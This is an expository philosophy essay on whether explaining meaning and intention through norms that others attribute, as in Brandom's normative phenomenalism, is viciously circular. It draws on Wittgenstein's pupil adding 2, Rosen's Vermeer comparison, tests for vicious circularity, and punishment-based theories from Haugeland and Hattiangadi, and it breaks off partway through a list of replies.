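# Whether explaining meaning through attributed norms is viciously circular

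## What the question is and the terms it needs

Some philosophers explain what a speaker means, or what an agent intends, in terms of the norms and attitudes that other people attribute to that speaker or agent. Critics object that this explanation is circular. People can attribute norms correctly or incorrectly, so the explanation seems to rely on the idea of correctness, which is what it was supposed to explain. The dispute grew out of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

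### The pupil who adds 2

A teacher trains a pupil to write out series of numbers on command. Given the order "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and he shows he can do this with numbers up to 1000. When the teacher has him continue past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. She tells him that he should have added 2 and should look at how he began the series. In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg quotes the replies that Wittgenstein imagines for him in section 185. The pupil says he thought this was how he should do it, or he points to the series and protests, "But I went on in the same way!"

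Nearly everyone who hears the story will say that the pupil has made a mistake. Yet there is a rule that his numbers fit exactly. Write s(n) for the number that comes after n. The teacher's rule and its rival are then:

- the teacher's rule: s(n) = n + 2 for every n;
- the rival rule: s(n) = n + 2 for n below 1000, and s(n) = n + 4 for n from 1000 upwards.

The two rules agree on everything the pupil wrote up to 1000. If he was following the teacher's rule, 1004 is an error, but if he was following the rival, it is right and the teacher has misunderstood him. What makes it true that he was following one rule and not the other? If the answer is that the teacher meant the ordinary series, the same question arises about her, because her own past sums are also finite and she had probably never thought about the step from 1000 to 1002.

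In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked whether the pupil has a definite rule in mind at all, which is a harder question than how the teacher could find out which rule it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the book the most widely discussed commentary on these passages. According to the sceptical argument that Kripke found in Wittgenstein, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* summarises it, no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what she means by her words. On this view, even an observer who knew everything about the pupil would find no fact that determines which rule the pupil has in mind. Philosophers who reject the sceptical conclusion still have to say which fact determines what a speaker means.

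### Why meaning involves correctness

The example does not depend on numbers. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, makes the general point with a colour word. If a speaker means green by "green", there are many truths about when her use of the word is correct. She would be correct to apply it to a lawn and incorrect to apply it to a ripe tomato, whatever she actually says. Intentions also set standards. A person who intends to post a letter but walks past the postbox has failed to meet the standard set by her own intention.

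The American philosopher Robert Brandom, whose *Making It Explicit* (1994) is central to the dispute, traces this thought to Kant. On his reading, as reconstructed in *Constructing Commitment* (Kiesselbach 2012), to judge or intend something is to commit oneself to accepting certain further judgements and rejecting others, and to performing certain actions and omitting others. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* says the general aim of Brandom's book is to replace representation, as the basic concept in the theory of meaning, with concepts drawn from social practice, above all that of a social norm.

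Some philosophers doubt that "correct" carries a real "ought" in these contexts. Boghossian once held that the normativity of meaning was just a new name for the fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. He later wrote that he had underestimated the objection that "correct" may here mean only "true", and that truth is not normative in any obvious sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* reports little consensus on the question. The pupil's case raises a problem even if this doubt is justified, because someone who replaces "correct" with "true" must still explain what makes "green" true of the green things and not of some odder collection. The charge of circularity, however, starts from the stronger claim that meaning is normative, which Brandom accepts.

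### Normative statuses and normative attitudes

A person has a *normative status* when a norm binds or permits her, so that some of her performances are correct and others incorrect. A *normative attitude* is taking or treating someone as having such a status, in practice or in words. For example, a pupil who has accepted the order to add 2 is obliged to write 1002 after 1000, and that obligation is a normative status. If he writes 1004 instead, his teacher shows a normative attitude by crossing it out or saying "that's wrong".

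Statuses can differ from attitudes. A tired teacher may mark a right answer wrong, and a whole class may accept a wrong one. In section 202 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein distinguishes obeying a rule from thinking that one is obeying it. Kiesselbach notes that Brandom, too, regards the difference between taking something to be appropriate and its being appropriate as central to any acceptable account of norms.

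The two basic statuses in Brandom's theory are *commitment* and *entitlement*, roughly obligation and permission in the giving of reasons. In an example of Hattiangadi's, someone who says that a thing is red commits herself to its being coloured, extended and not blue. Whether she is entitled to the claim depends on her reasons for it, such as having seen the thing in good light. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements as they talk, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

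### The regress of rules

Early in *Making It Explicit* (pp. 18–30), Brandom uses two arguments from Wittgenstein, each against a simple theory of what a norm is. One is *regulism*, the view that every norm is an explicit rule that a person could write down or recite. Regulism is appealing because statutes and the printed rules of chess are explicit rules, and because Kant, as Brandom reads him, modelled norms in general on law.

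A regulist will say that the rule "add 2" makes 1004 wrong. But people can apply a rule well or badly, and the pupil believes he has applied this one well. He understands "add 2" as the teacher would understand "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". If every norm is an explicit rule, his application can be wrong only because of a further rule about how to apply "add 2". Suppose that rule is "do at each step the same as you did at the step before". The pupil can accept this too and believe he is following it, since he counts the move from 1000 to 1004 as doing the same. A rule for the word "same" would meet the same difficulty. The regulist never arrives at a rule that fixes its own application, and without one, nothing makes any of the pupil's numbers right or wrong.

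Hattiangadi applies the argument to the word "green". The rule for the word might be that it applies to all and only green things. Someone could interpret that rule as allowing "green" for green things examined before tomorrow and for blue things from then on. This interpretation resembles the predicate "grue", which Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about induction. A rule that excluded it would also have a content and need interpreting. Even a being with unlimited memory, who could survey the whole infinite list of rules, would find that each rule needs the next one to interpret it.

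Brandom concludes that some norms must be implicit in what people do. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, connects this with Wittgenstein's remark, in section 219, that one follows a rule blindly, and he describes this ability as a kind of know-how. A person knows how to ride a bicycle or draw an inference if she can tell correct from incorrect ways of doing it, both when she does it herself and when she responds to others doing it. Explicit rules come later and state norms that people already follow.

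### The gerrymandering problem

Once norms are located in practice, the obvious next step is *regularism*, the view that a norm is nothing more than a regularity of behaviour or disposition. A regularist says 1004 is wrong because it breaks the pattern of the pupil's earlier numbers.

Brandom answers that there is no such thing as *the* pattern of a stretch of past behaviour. If the pupil's list so far ends at the number N, then for every whole number k the list fits the rule "add 2 until you reach N, and add k from then on". With k = 2 this is the teacher's rule. With N = 1000 and k = 4 it is the rival. There are infinitely many such rules, and each gives a different next number. Longer training would not help, because if the teacher had taken the pupil to 10,000, the list would still have fitted infinitely many rules that diverge after 10,000. The regularist also cannot find an error by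 looking back. The complete series, including 1004, 1008 and 1012, is regular by the rival rule, so a theorist who is free to choose the pattern can count any performance as correct. Brandom calls this the *gerrymandering problem*, after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to get a desired result.

Kiesselbach takes the difficulty to hold however simple or visible a regularity is. On this view, it remains even if "add 2" is plainly the simplest of these patterns. This seems right as far as the record alone goes. A list of numbers does not contain a preference for simple continuations, and a theorist who adds one has to explain why simplicity should decide what the pupil *ought* to write.

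### The objection from dispositions

A regularist may appeal to what the pupil would do, not just what he has done. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet, and a pupil can likewise have dispositions that cover steps he never reaches. These dispositions seem to narrow the many patterns that fit his past behavior to one.

A pupil's dispositions can pick out the wrong rule. Suppose a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 is disposed to write 1004 after 1000. If the norm that binds him is whatever he is disposed to do, then 1004 is correct, and so would any other number be if he were disposed to write it. Nobody can violate such a norm. Brandom objects (p. 29) that a theory of this kind loses the contrast between correct and mistaken performance, and with it everything normative.

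The natural way to repair a dispositional theory is to count only the dispositions that a person has when he is attentive and his brain is working properly. But then "properly" needs explaining. *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, a shorter paper by Kiesselbach, raises this problem against attempts to equate a norm with a piece of neurological machinery. Either the theory must still explain how to tell that the machinery is working properly, or it misses that a norm specifies what should happen, not what will happen. Hattiangadi thinks that Brandom dismisses dispositional theories too quickly, and their defenders have replies.

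Explicit rules lead to the regress and bare behaviour leads to the gerrymandering problem, so the two problems together form a dilemma. Hattiangadi's paper is mainly about whether Brandom escapes it. A second dilemma, about circularity, concerns the proposal he hopes will let him escape the first.

### Explaining norms by attitudes

Brandom's proposal brings in other people. A pupil considered alone has only his own dispositions, which he cannot go against, but a teacher can let his numbers stand or strike them out, so his performances now have something they can fail to meet. Brandom's thesis, *normative phenomenalism*, is that such normative attitudes institute normative statuses. He plans to explain first what it is to take a performance as correct in a practice, and then to explain being correct in terms of such attitudes (p. 25). For Brandom, whether 1004 is wrong depends in the end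 on what people treat as wrong, whereas common sense tends to hold that the teacher strikes it out because it is wrong. Kiesselbach uses the term *practical attitudes* for dispositions to treat performances as correct or incorrect, described without normative terms. An example is the teacher's tendency to mark the page when certain numerals appear on it.

*Interpretationism*, or interpretivism, is the view that to have a belief, an intention or a meaning is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Its two best-known forms come from Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* covers both. Davidson imagined an interpreter constructing a theory of meaning for a speaker's unknown language. Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational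 agent with beliefs and desires.

Views of this kind raise the question of whether attribution is *interpreter-relative*, meaning that the truth of an attribution depends on who makes it or on that person's standards and beliefs. Suppose the teacher thinks the pupil is adding 2 and slipped at 1000, while a visitor to the class thinks he is following the rival rule correctly. One of them may simply be wrong, so their disagreement alone does not show that attribution is relative. It is relative if "he made a mistake" is true by the teacher's standards, false by the visitor's, and has no truth value apart from any standards. Brandom comes close to this view when he writes, in a passage that Salis quotes, that norms are "in an important sense in the eye of the beholder".

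A philosopher can make meaning depend on attribution without going so far, for example by holding that only the best interpretation of the pupil counts. But "best" is a normative term here, as is "correctly" in the definition of interpretationism, and critics focus on terms like these.

### The dilemma

A theorist who explains statuses by attitudes has to describe the attitudes in some vocabulary. He can say that the teacher makes a red mark when numerals of certain shapes appear. He can also say that she treats 1004 as a mistake and is right to. The second description uses normative terms twice, to say what she takes the number to be and to assess her response. Kiesselbach locates the worry about Brandom in that assessment. It is hard to see how recognising something as appropriate could lead to its actually being appropriate, and appealing to someone else's response only raises the same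 question about that person.

A circle is *vicious* when it prevents an account from explaining what its author meant it to explain. Gideon Rosen brought this charge against Brandom in 1997, and Kiesselbach, who defends Brandom, sets out the dilemma to which it belongs. The steps of the dilemma are as follows.

1. If a speaker means something by a word, or an agent intends something, then she has a normative status: some of her performances are correct and others incorrect.
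2. According to the accounts in question, she has this status because of the attitudes that people take, or would take, towards her.
3. A theorist who gives such an account must describe those attitudes either without normative terms or with them.
4. Suppose that he uses no normative terms. The attitudes are then dispositions to respond in certain ways, and the facts about them fit indefinitely many norms. His account captures regularities in people's responses, and no determinate normative status follows from it. This is the *first horn*.
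5. Suppose that he does use normative terms, and describes people as attributing a norm correctly or as responding to a performance in the appropriate way. His account then presupposes normative statuses, which are what he set out to explain, and the circle is vicious. This is the *second horn*.
6. Either way, the appeal to attitudes fails to explain what it is to have a normative status, and so, by step 1, it fails to explain what it is to mean or intend something.

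## The argument that the circle is vicious

Rosen made his charge in *Who Makes the Rules Around Here?* (1997), a discussion of *Making It Explicit*. The charge concerns the step from the attitudes people actually take to the attitudes they take correctly.

### From actual attitudes to correct ones

Suppose every teacher who has marked the series "+2" has struck out 1004 after 1000 and let 1002 stand. Their marks fit the norm "add 2", but they also fit a norm requiring 1002 until the end of this year and 1004 from then on, since no teacher has yet marked next year's work. The gerrymandering problem therefore arises for the teachers' marks just as it did for the pupil's numbers. The teachers' dispositions are more facts of the same sort. Marchettoni (2014) argues in *Brandom’s Theory of the Institution of Norms* that talk of normative attitudes translates into non-normative talk of dispositions,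 and that Brandom therefore fails to separate norms from regularities of behaviour. Hattiangadi holds that the same is true even when the attitudes include sanctions.

In a passage that Kiesselbach quotes (p. 626), Brandom denies that talk of statuses can be replaced by talk of the attitudes people actually adopt. Talk of statuses, he writes, "can in general be traded in only for talk of proprieties" that govern how people adopt and alter their attitudes. A propriety is a norm about what it is proper to do. So whether the pupil's answer of 1004 is correct depends on how his teachers ought to mark it, not on how they actually mark it.

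This concession gives Rosen his opening. Applied to the pupil, the argument has three steps.

1. Since the attitudes that people actually take do not settle whether 1004 is incorrect, the attitudes that settle it must be those that people take correctly, or would be correct to take.
2. An attitude that it is correct to take has a normative status, just as a correct number does.
3. Brandom has therefore explained the status of a number by the status of an attitude, and what it is for anything to have a normative status remains unexplained.

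The first step needs the most scrutiny, because it assumes that if the attitudes people actually take are not enough, only correct attitudes will do. There may be other candidates, such as the attitudes people would settle on after long discussion. Someone who appeals to such attitudes has to show that "long discussion" does not implicitly mean "discussion conducted properly", and that the outcome would be a norm and not just a widespread habit.

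Kiesselbach points out that Brandom leaves the worry about circularity until the very end of his book. The theory of meaning that fills the 500 pages in the middle uses commitments, entitlements and proprieties throughout. If Rosen is right, that theory depends on a notion that Brandom promised to explain and did not.

### The Vermeer comparison

Rosen compares Brandom's account to the statement "that is an authentic Vermeer just in case it is correctly attributed to Vermeer" (p. 167). A forgery case shows how someone might arrive at such a statement. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius attributed a newly discovered *Supper at Emmaus* to the Dutch painter Johannes Vermeer, and a museum in Rotterdam acquired it. In 1945 the forger Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it.

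The claim that a painting is a Vermeer just in case experts attribute it to Vermeer is false, because experts attributed the *Supper at Emmaus* to him for some years although he had not painted it. Adding the word "correctly" removes the counterexample, since Bredius's attribution was incorrect. To cover a Vermeer that lies unnoticed in an attic as well, the claim must say that attributing the painting to Vermeer *would* be correct. That version is true of every painting, but it does not help anyone who wants to know what makes a painting a Vermeer. Bredius's attribution was incorrect because Vermeer had not painted the picture. Who painted a picture explains whether an attribution is correct, but the claim is easily read as saying that the correctness of the attribution explains who painted the picture.

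The two versions of the claim correspond to the two horns of the dilemma, but the comparison understates Brandom's difficulty in one respect. An art historian can give up the statement about correct attribution without losing anything, because she can say that a Vermeer is a painting that Vermeer painted. Brandom has no such fact to appeal to. If he said that the teacher is right to strike out 1004 because 1004 is wrong independently of anyone's attitudes, he would give up normative phenomenalism.

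Shapiro (2004), in *Brandom on the Normativity of Meaning*, suspects that Brandom came to his view by sliding from one project into another. The first project is to explain what people are *doing* when they take something to be so, leaving aside what its being so consists in. Applied to paintings, it would describe what an expert does when she attributes a canvas to Vermeer: she vouches for it, accepts the blame if it turns out to be a forgery, and entitles a dealer to ask a higher price. This description is not circular. The second project is to explain what being so *consists in*, and its answer is that being so consists in being properly taken to be so. Shapiro finds the slide in Brandom's remark that being true "is then to be understood as being properly taken-true" (p. 291), and calls the thought unhelpful at best.

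If Shapiro is right, Rosen's comparison applies to the second project but not the first. Shapiro defends Brandom in roughly this way. He takes Rosen to be complaining that two of Brandom's commitments conflict. Brandom wants to make norms less mysterious by showing how they belong to the natural world, but he also explains them by further norms, which he never reduces to anything else. Shapiro answers that Brandom arguably relies mainly on describing what people do when they attribute norms to remove the mystery. This reply only partly succeeds, because Brandom also says what having a status consists in, and Shapiro himself criticises how Brandom carries out that project.

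### A circle and a regress

Critics can object that the explanation is circular or that it leads to an infinite regress, and the two objections are easy to confuse. A circular explanation eventually relies on what it was meant to explain, while in a regress each explanation needs a new one, without end.

Suppose that 1004 is incorrect because the teacher is right to strike it out. On Brandom's view, another attitude must make her right, such as that of a school inspector who approves of her marking. If the inspector has to be right too, someone else must be right about the inspector. No fact in this series depends on itself, but every step explains one case of correctness by another, so the account always uses the *concept* of correctness it is explaining. The account can therefore be a regress in the facts and a circle in the concepts. It becomes a circle in the facts as well if the series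 returns to an earlier step, for example if the inspector is right because the teacher rightly accepts the inspector's authority.

An endless series can be harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and it is true that this is true, and so on. Each later truth depends on the one before it, and the first depends on the weather. With the marks, the earlier statuses depend on the later ones. The status of the number depends on the status of the mark, which depends on the inspector's approval, and nothing in the series has a status independently of the rest. Shapiro similarly says that the proprieties that make up meaning hold in virtue of further proprieties, which govern the practice of attributing them, so that there are normative statuses "all the way down". Uriah Kriegel raises a regress with the same direction of dependence against interpretationism, with interpreters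 in place of teachers and inspectors.

### Repetition of the defined term

There are at least three tests for whether a circular account is vicious, and they do not always give the same result. The easiest is to check whether the definition contains the term it defines. A dictionary that defines "correct" as "rightly regarded as correct" fails this test.

Which words would make an account circular depends on what the theorist is trying to define. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, makes this point about Brandom's larger project of explaining what it is to have thoughts and to mean things by words. Lauer says that Brandom must do without semantic and intentional terms "on pain of circularity". If Brandom described some of the performances in a practice as expressing thoughts, or as saying that something is so, he would make the account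 trivial. He may describe them as undertaking commitments, because he proposes to explain meaning in normative terms.

Brandom can therefore use the word "correct" while he is explaining meaning by norms. When he goes on to explain norms by attitudes, the word repeats what he is trying to explain, and Rosen's objection applies. But Lauer's restriction also creates a difficulty. "The teacher takes 1004 to be incorrect" looks like a report of her thought that 1004 is incorrect. If it is, the description of her attitude contains an intentional term as well as a normative one, and Brandom may not use it even in explaining meaning. He has to describe her attitude as something she does with the pupil's page, without already crediting her with a thought about correctness.

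Checking whether a definition repeats the term it defines is an unreliable test for vicious circularity, because it can give both false positives and false negatives. For example, someone could define a Vermeer as a painting that an accurate catalogue lists as the work of Delft's most famous painter. This definition doesn't use Vermeer's name, but it is still viciously circular, because nobody can tell whether the catalogue is accurate without knowing who painted the picture.

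Other accounts repeat the term they explain without being viciously circular. A standard example is the claim that a thing is red if and only if normal viewers in normal light would judge it to be red. The word "red" occurs twice, but a psychologist could find out what viewers judge by showing them a tomato and recording their answers, without first deciding whether the tomato is red.

Lloyd Humberstone drew the relevant distinction in *Two Types of Circularity* (1997). An account is *analytically* circular if it uses the concept it is an account of. It is *inferentially* circular if we must already know whether the concept applies to find out whether the stated conditions hold. The claim about red is analytically circular, and it would not teach the concept to someone who lacked it, since she would not understand what the viewers were judging. It need not be inferentially circular, because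 the second "red" occurs inside a report of what people judge.

If a normal viewer is one who gets colours right, the psychologist cannot pick out her viewers without knowing which things are red, and the claim is no better than the one about Vermeer. She needs another way to choose them, such as a test of whether they can distinguish the samples that most people can.

The same distinction shows that the word "correctly" causes the problem in Rosen's comparison. In "correctly attributed to Vermeer", the painter's name is part of a report of what someone attributes, where it is as harmless as the second "red". But "correctly" is outside that report and assesses the attribution. The adverb causes the same problem in "1004 is correct just in case people correctly take it to be correct".

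### Facts that depend on themselves

A stricter test is whether the account makes some fact depend on itself. Brandom's phenomenalism is a thesis about dependence. In the formula that Lauer quotes, which things are of a certain kind *supervenes* on which things people take to be of that kind. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. So if two villages were alike in what their people treat as correct, they would also have to be alike in what is correct there. This claim is substantial and may be false. Replacing "treat" with "properly treat" turns it into the claim that two villages cannot differ in what is correct unless they differ in which treatings are correct. Since treating something as correct is itself a performance that can be correct or incorrect, this comes close to the claim that villages that differ in what is correct differ in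 what is correct.

Trafford (2017), in *Reconstructing Intersubjective Norms*, argues that Brandom's theory of conversation has a dependence of this kind. Each speaker works out what a remark commits someone to by adding the remark to what she already accepts. A chemist who says that a liquid is an acid may take this to commit her to its turning litmus paper red. A cook who hears her may take her to be committed only to its tasting sour. Since no two people accept exactly the same things, every hearer would to some extent misunderstand every speaker. To prevent this, Trafford argues, Brandom needs a framework that speakers share, either an implicit logical structure or the standpoint of a community. Either framework contains norms of reasoning, which would have to be in place before the conversations that, according to Brandom, institute them.

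Trafford adds that Brandom ties the practice of sanctioning to membership in a community, and that the practice may in turn determine who is a member. Suppose a visitor to the classroom approves of 1004. His approval does not count if he is not a competent judge of arithmetic. But if a competent judge is someone who gives the marks that the norm requires, then whose attitudes can determine the norm already depends on the norm itself.

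Both arguments are weaker than they look if "before" refers only to time, because yesterday's conversations can institute a norm that governs today's without any norm depending on itself. Brandom does bring in history in his later writings, where an attitude can be a response to earlier attitudes, including those of people long dead. Kiesselbach thinks this leaves the charge of circularity as strong as it was, and he seems to be right. Even if later norms depend on earlier ones, there was a time before any language existed, so the first norms must have come from attitudes that no norm governed, and such attitudes fit too many norms. Trafford's argument about conversation has the further weakness of depending on the need for a shared framework. Kevin Scharp, from whom he takes the problem of misunderstanding, thinks Brandom can solve it by attending to the relations between individual speakers.

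### What the account excludes

The remaining test is to ask which possibilities an account rules out. An account of correctness ought to exclude at least some ways of sorting performances into correct and incorrect. Take the following rule, which is the Vermeer statement adapted to norms:

- x is correct just in case taking x to be correct is correct.

Apply it to two performances, writing 1002 after 1000 and writing 1004 after 1000. To mark a number right is to take it to be correct, so the rule links each number to a mark. There are four ways of assigning "correct" and "incorrect" to the two numbers:

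| Writing 1002 | Marking 1002 right | Writing 1004 | Marking 1004 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | correct | correct |
| correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| incorrect | incorrect | correct | correct |
| incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

Every row satisfies the rule. The marks are performances too, so the rule also links each mark to the act of approving it, and each act of approval to a further one. No contradiction arises at any level as long as every act in the chain is right if the number that starts it is right, and wrong if that number is wrong. In the first row, both continuations are right. The second row is the ordinary view of the pupil. In the third, he is right to write 1004 and his teacher would be wrong to write 1002. In the last, both continuations are wrong.

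The rule connects numbers with marks, since it excludes any case in which 1004 is incorrect and the teacher is correct to mark it right. But it does not restrict which numbers are correct. Adding more performances does not change this, because for n numbers there are 2ⁿ ways to label each one correct or incorrect, and the rule permits them all.

There are also four possible assignments of "red" and "not red" to a tomato and a lawn. The claim about red excludes three of them, because normal viewers would judge the tomato to be red and the lawn not to be. The claim repeats the word "red" but still distinguishes the tomato from the lawn, because it ties a thing's colour to how normal viewers would judge it, which an observer can find out independently.

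Following the same pattern, we could say that x is correct just in case most people would take it to be correct. If we can say what it is to take something to be correct without appealing to what is correct, this account of norms rules out as much as the claim about red does, and it makes no fact depend on itself. Brandom cannot accept it as it stands, because of the gerrymandering problem and because most people could then never be wrong about what is correct. Adding the adverb "correctly" allows for shared mistakes but makes the account uninformative.

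Shapiro argues that a requirement Brandom places on theories of meaning is empty in a related way. The requirement is that we be able to derive how people ought to use an expression from whatever the theory says its meaning consists in. In Brandom's own theory, the meaning of a sentence consists in its inferential role, that is, in the norms for reasoning to it and from it. He therefore needs to derive from the role of "the lawn is green" that the sentence is true just in case the lawn is green. According to Shapiro, he can do so only by using a premise from his own theory, that the sentence expresses the claim it does *because* it has that role. An absurd theory on which a sentence has its meaning because of its spelling could meet the requirement in the same way. Given its premise that sentences spelled this way express the claim that the lawn is green, the same conclusion follows. Meeting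 the requirement therefore does not count in favour of Brandom's theory, since any theory can meet it by assuming itself.

### Circular definitions that work

Some definitions settle what a term applies to even though they use that term. In *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993), Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap treat a circular definition as a procedure for improving a guess. We start with any hypothesis about which things the term applies to, use it to evaluate the defining condition, and obtain a new hypothesis, then repeat. If a thing ends up classified the same way whatever the starting hypothesis, the definition settles whether the term applies to it.

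For example, suppose that someone is a member of a club if and only if they founded it or a member admitted them. Ada founded the club and admitted Ben, Ben admitted Cleo, and nobody admitted Dan. Suppose we start by guessing that Dan is the only member, which is wrong about all four people.

- In the first round Ada comes in as the founder. Dan drops out, because nobody admitted him. Ben stays out, because the guess did not count Ada as a member.
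- In the second round Ben comes in, because Ada now counts as a member.
- In the third round Cleo comes in, and after that nothing changes.

Starting from the guess that all four are members gives the same result. The definition is worded circularly, but it determines who is a member.

This procedure gives a different result for Rosen's target. If we guess that 1002 and every act of approving it are correct, and that 1004 and every act of approving it are incorrect, the rule returns that same guess. It also returns the guesses in the other three rows of the table. A well-known parallel is the sentence "this sentence is true". We can suppose that it is true or that it is false without difficulty, and for that reason no fact seems to settle whether it is true.

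The club comes closer to Brandom's subject if we add Eve and Finn, who have admitted each other but whom nobody else has admitted. If we guess that both are members, they remain members in every round, and if we guess that neither is, neither ever becomes one, so their recognition of each other doesn't by itself determine whether they are members. Cleo's membership is secure because it leads back to Ada, who did not need anyone to admit her. A critic will therefore ask what plays Ada's part when people institute norms by recognising one another.

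### What a reply has to do

A defender of Brandom can accept that Brandom's account is circular but must show that the circle is not vicious. This requires showing something different for each test of viciousness.

To deal with the repetition of "correct", he can describe attitudes without using the word. He can also keep the word and argue that it is harmless there, as "red" is in a report that people judge something to be red. Or, if he only wants to describe what people do when they call something correct, he can deny that he is offering a definition.

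The test of dependence requires an order, so the defender has to name something that normative statuses depend on and that does not already have a normative status. A defender who thinks statuses and attitudes can support each other has to explain how their case differs from that of Eve and Finn.

The test of exclusion is the hardest to satisfy by rewording. The defender must point to facts that rule out the right rows in the table, so that the pupil who writes 1004 has made a mistake. The defender must also allow for the possibility that everyone is wrong at once, since Rosen separately questions whether attitudes can yield objective norms. Facts about what people do, described without normative terms, would certainly exclude some rows, but the dispute over regularities is about whether they could exclude enough.

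## Explaining norms without normative terms

Some philosophers accept the first horn of the dilemma and deny that it is fatal. They describe attitudes in non-normative terms, as dispositions to act and respond, and argue that these dispositions are enough for there to be norms, perhaps together with some further natural fact. The simplest of these theories start from punishment.

### Haugeland's conformists

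Haugeland (1982), in *Heidegger on Being a Person*, imagines a community of creatures and assumes only that they are conformists. They copy one another, and they are censorious, meaning that they try to suppress deviation and make their neighbours act as everyone else does. Both tendencies are innate. The creatures must be able to tell circumstances apart and to change one another's dispositions, for example with a slap or a reward, but they need not think, reason or speak.

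Haugeland compares the result to herding. Cattle that like company will form herds with empty land between them, but this liking does not determine how many herds there are or where they graze. Pressure to conform likewise pulls a community's dispositions into clusters, with few in between, and Haugeland calls these clusters norms. Like a herd, a norm can outlast all its original members.

Haugeland thinks the clusters deserve the name "norms" because censure produces and maintains them. When someone steps outside a cluster, their behavior is unusual, and the others also censure it. He contrasts norms with conventions as David Lewis defined them in *Convention* (1969). A convention, such as driving on the left, persists because each person is better off following it as long as the others do. Haugeland's conformists don't weigh whether following a norm benefits them, and it may benefit nobody.

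Suppose nobody had ever written down the rules of chess, and people learned them only by copying others and being corrected. Players would still have to respond to the king differently from the other pieces, and the king would figure in many norms: it starts on a certain square, moves one square at a time, and must not stay under attack. Haugeland says that conformist norms institute sorts of things, including tools, in this way. An ape that reaches for bananas with a stick may succeed or fail, but it cannot misuse the stick, whereas someone who carves graffiti with a screwdriver misuses it even if she carves well.

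The theory also needs an account of whose behaviour a punishment corrects, and Haugeland answers with the example of a community whose members are beehives. If stinging one bee suppresses whatever any bee in her hive has just been doing, the other hives can keep a hive away from forbidden flowers by stinging the sisters of the bee that visited them. The hive is the unit that the community holds to account, because the stings change the hive's behaviour. We can identify this unit by describing only the stings and their effects.

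### The hut and the leaf

Brandom discusses a theory of this kind in *Making It Explicit* (pp. 34–36). In his example, a community without language has a norm that people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a certain kind of tree. Its members beat anyone who enters without such a leaf. We can follow one villager, Mara, to see what the beatings add to a mere regularity in behavior.

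1. Mara shows a leaf whenever she enters the hut. Her behaviour conforms to the norm, but so would that of a goat that always wandered in with the right leaf in its mouth.
2. Mara also beats people who enter without a leaf. In doing so, she treats their entering as wrong, and this is how she acknowledges the norm.
3. One night Mara slips in without a leaf, and the next morning she beats a neighbour for doing the same. She has broken a norm that she acknowledges. A visitor who always wears a garland of the right leaves, and never beats anyone, obeys the norm without acknowledging it.
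4. Mara may be disposed to slip in every night. This does not make it permissible, because the norm depends on what the villagers are disposed to punish, and they would beat her if they caught her.

The fourth step answers the objection that nobody could violate a norm that consisted in her own dispositions. Haugeland similarly says that each disposition to act in a certain way comes with a separate disposition to censure those who fail to, so a creature can even censure its own failures. Punishment theories therefore explain how a person can be wrong by a standard she applies to others, which simple regularism cannot explain.

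### What twenty punishments leave open

Suppose the villagers have so far beaten twenty people, all of whom entered without a leaf, and have never beaten anyone who entered with one. Nobody has yet tried to enter with a withered leaf, half a leaf, or a leaf painted on bark, or during a fire. If there are ten such untested cases, and a norm can permit or forbid each separately, then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 norms fit the twenty beatings equally well. One of them requires a leaf until the next harvest and forbids leaves afterwards. This is the gerrymandering problem again, applied to punishments.

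The villagers' dispositions would settle the ten cases, since there is presumably a fact about whether they would beat someone who held up half a leaf. But punishments can be mistaken too. Suppose a guard with poor eyesight beats a woman at dusk although she is holding the right leaf. He was disposed to do so, since at dusk he cannot tell that leaf from others. If the norm forbids whatever the guards are disposed to punish, it forbids entering with the right leaf at dusk, and the guard made no mistake. We could appeal to the villagers who would beat the guard for his error, but the same problem arises for them, because their eyesight may be poor too.

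Haugeland can say that the guard is a stray, whose disposition lies outside the cluster of the other villagers' dispositions. This allows individuals to err, as long as most people do not err in the same way. But dispositions are near or far from one another only by some measure of similarity. On Haugeland's account, conformists come to act alike in like circumstances. Someone might bar people without leaves now and people with leaves after the harvest. By one measure she acts alike throughout, and by another she changes what she does. Haugeland needs a reason to prefer one measure, and the tendency to conform does not supply it.

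Brandom agrees that punishment in this sense is not enough. He writes that there is "no such thing as the regularity that is being reinforced" by a set of responses (p. 36). He concludes that the assessments must themselves be subject to norms, and he allows for sanctions that consist in a change of someone's normative status. Hattiangadi asks whether he is entitled to this move.

### John and Emma

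On Hattiangadi's reading, Brandom explains statuses by attributions, attributions by practical attitudes, and these attitudes by dispositions to impose sanctions. Brandom insists he is not reducing norms to anything natural, but he also says the abilities he starts from are "not magical, mysterious or extraordinary" and are built from reliable dispositions to respond to stimuli. He begins with creatures who cannot yet talk and do not yet have concepts, because his account is supposed to show where concepts come from.

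Hattiangadi tests the account on two such creatures. John points at something and makes the sounds "that's red". Emma hears him and becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others. Later she punishes him. The commitment he broke could be to say "that's not blue" or to say "that's not grue". Emma cannot have had either commitment in mind, because she cannot yet think. Her disposition to punish him does not settle which it was either, if Brandom is right that dispositions do not determine a norm. So she attributed no particular commitment to John.

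If Emma *can* think about what John has committed himself to, her attribution has a content, and she can get it right or wrong. Something must then determine which standard applies to it. If what she regularly does determines the standard, the gerrymandering problem returns. If a rule she has grasped determines it, we can ask whether she grasped the rule correctly, and the regress of rules begins.

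Hattiangadi considers three replies on Brandom's behalf.

- Emma might be able to detect normative statuses, as she detects colours. Then the statuses would exist before anyone attributed them, and Brandom holds that norms are our own creation.
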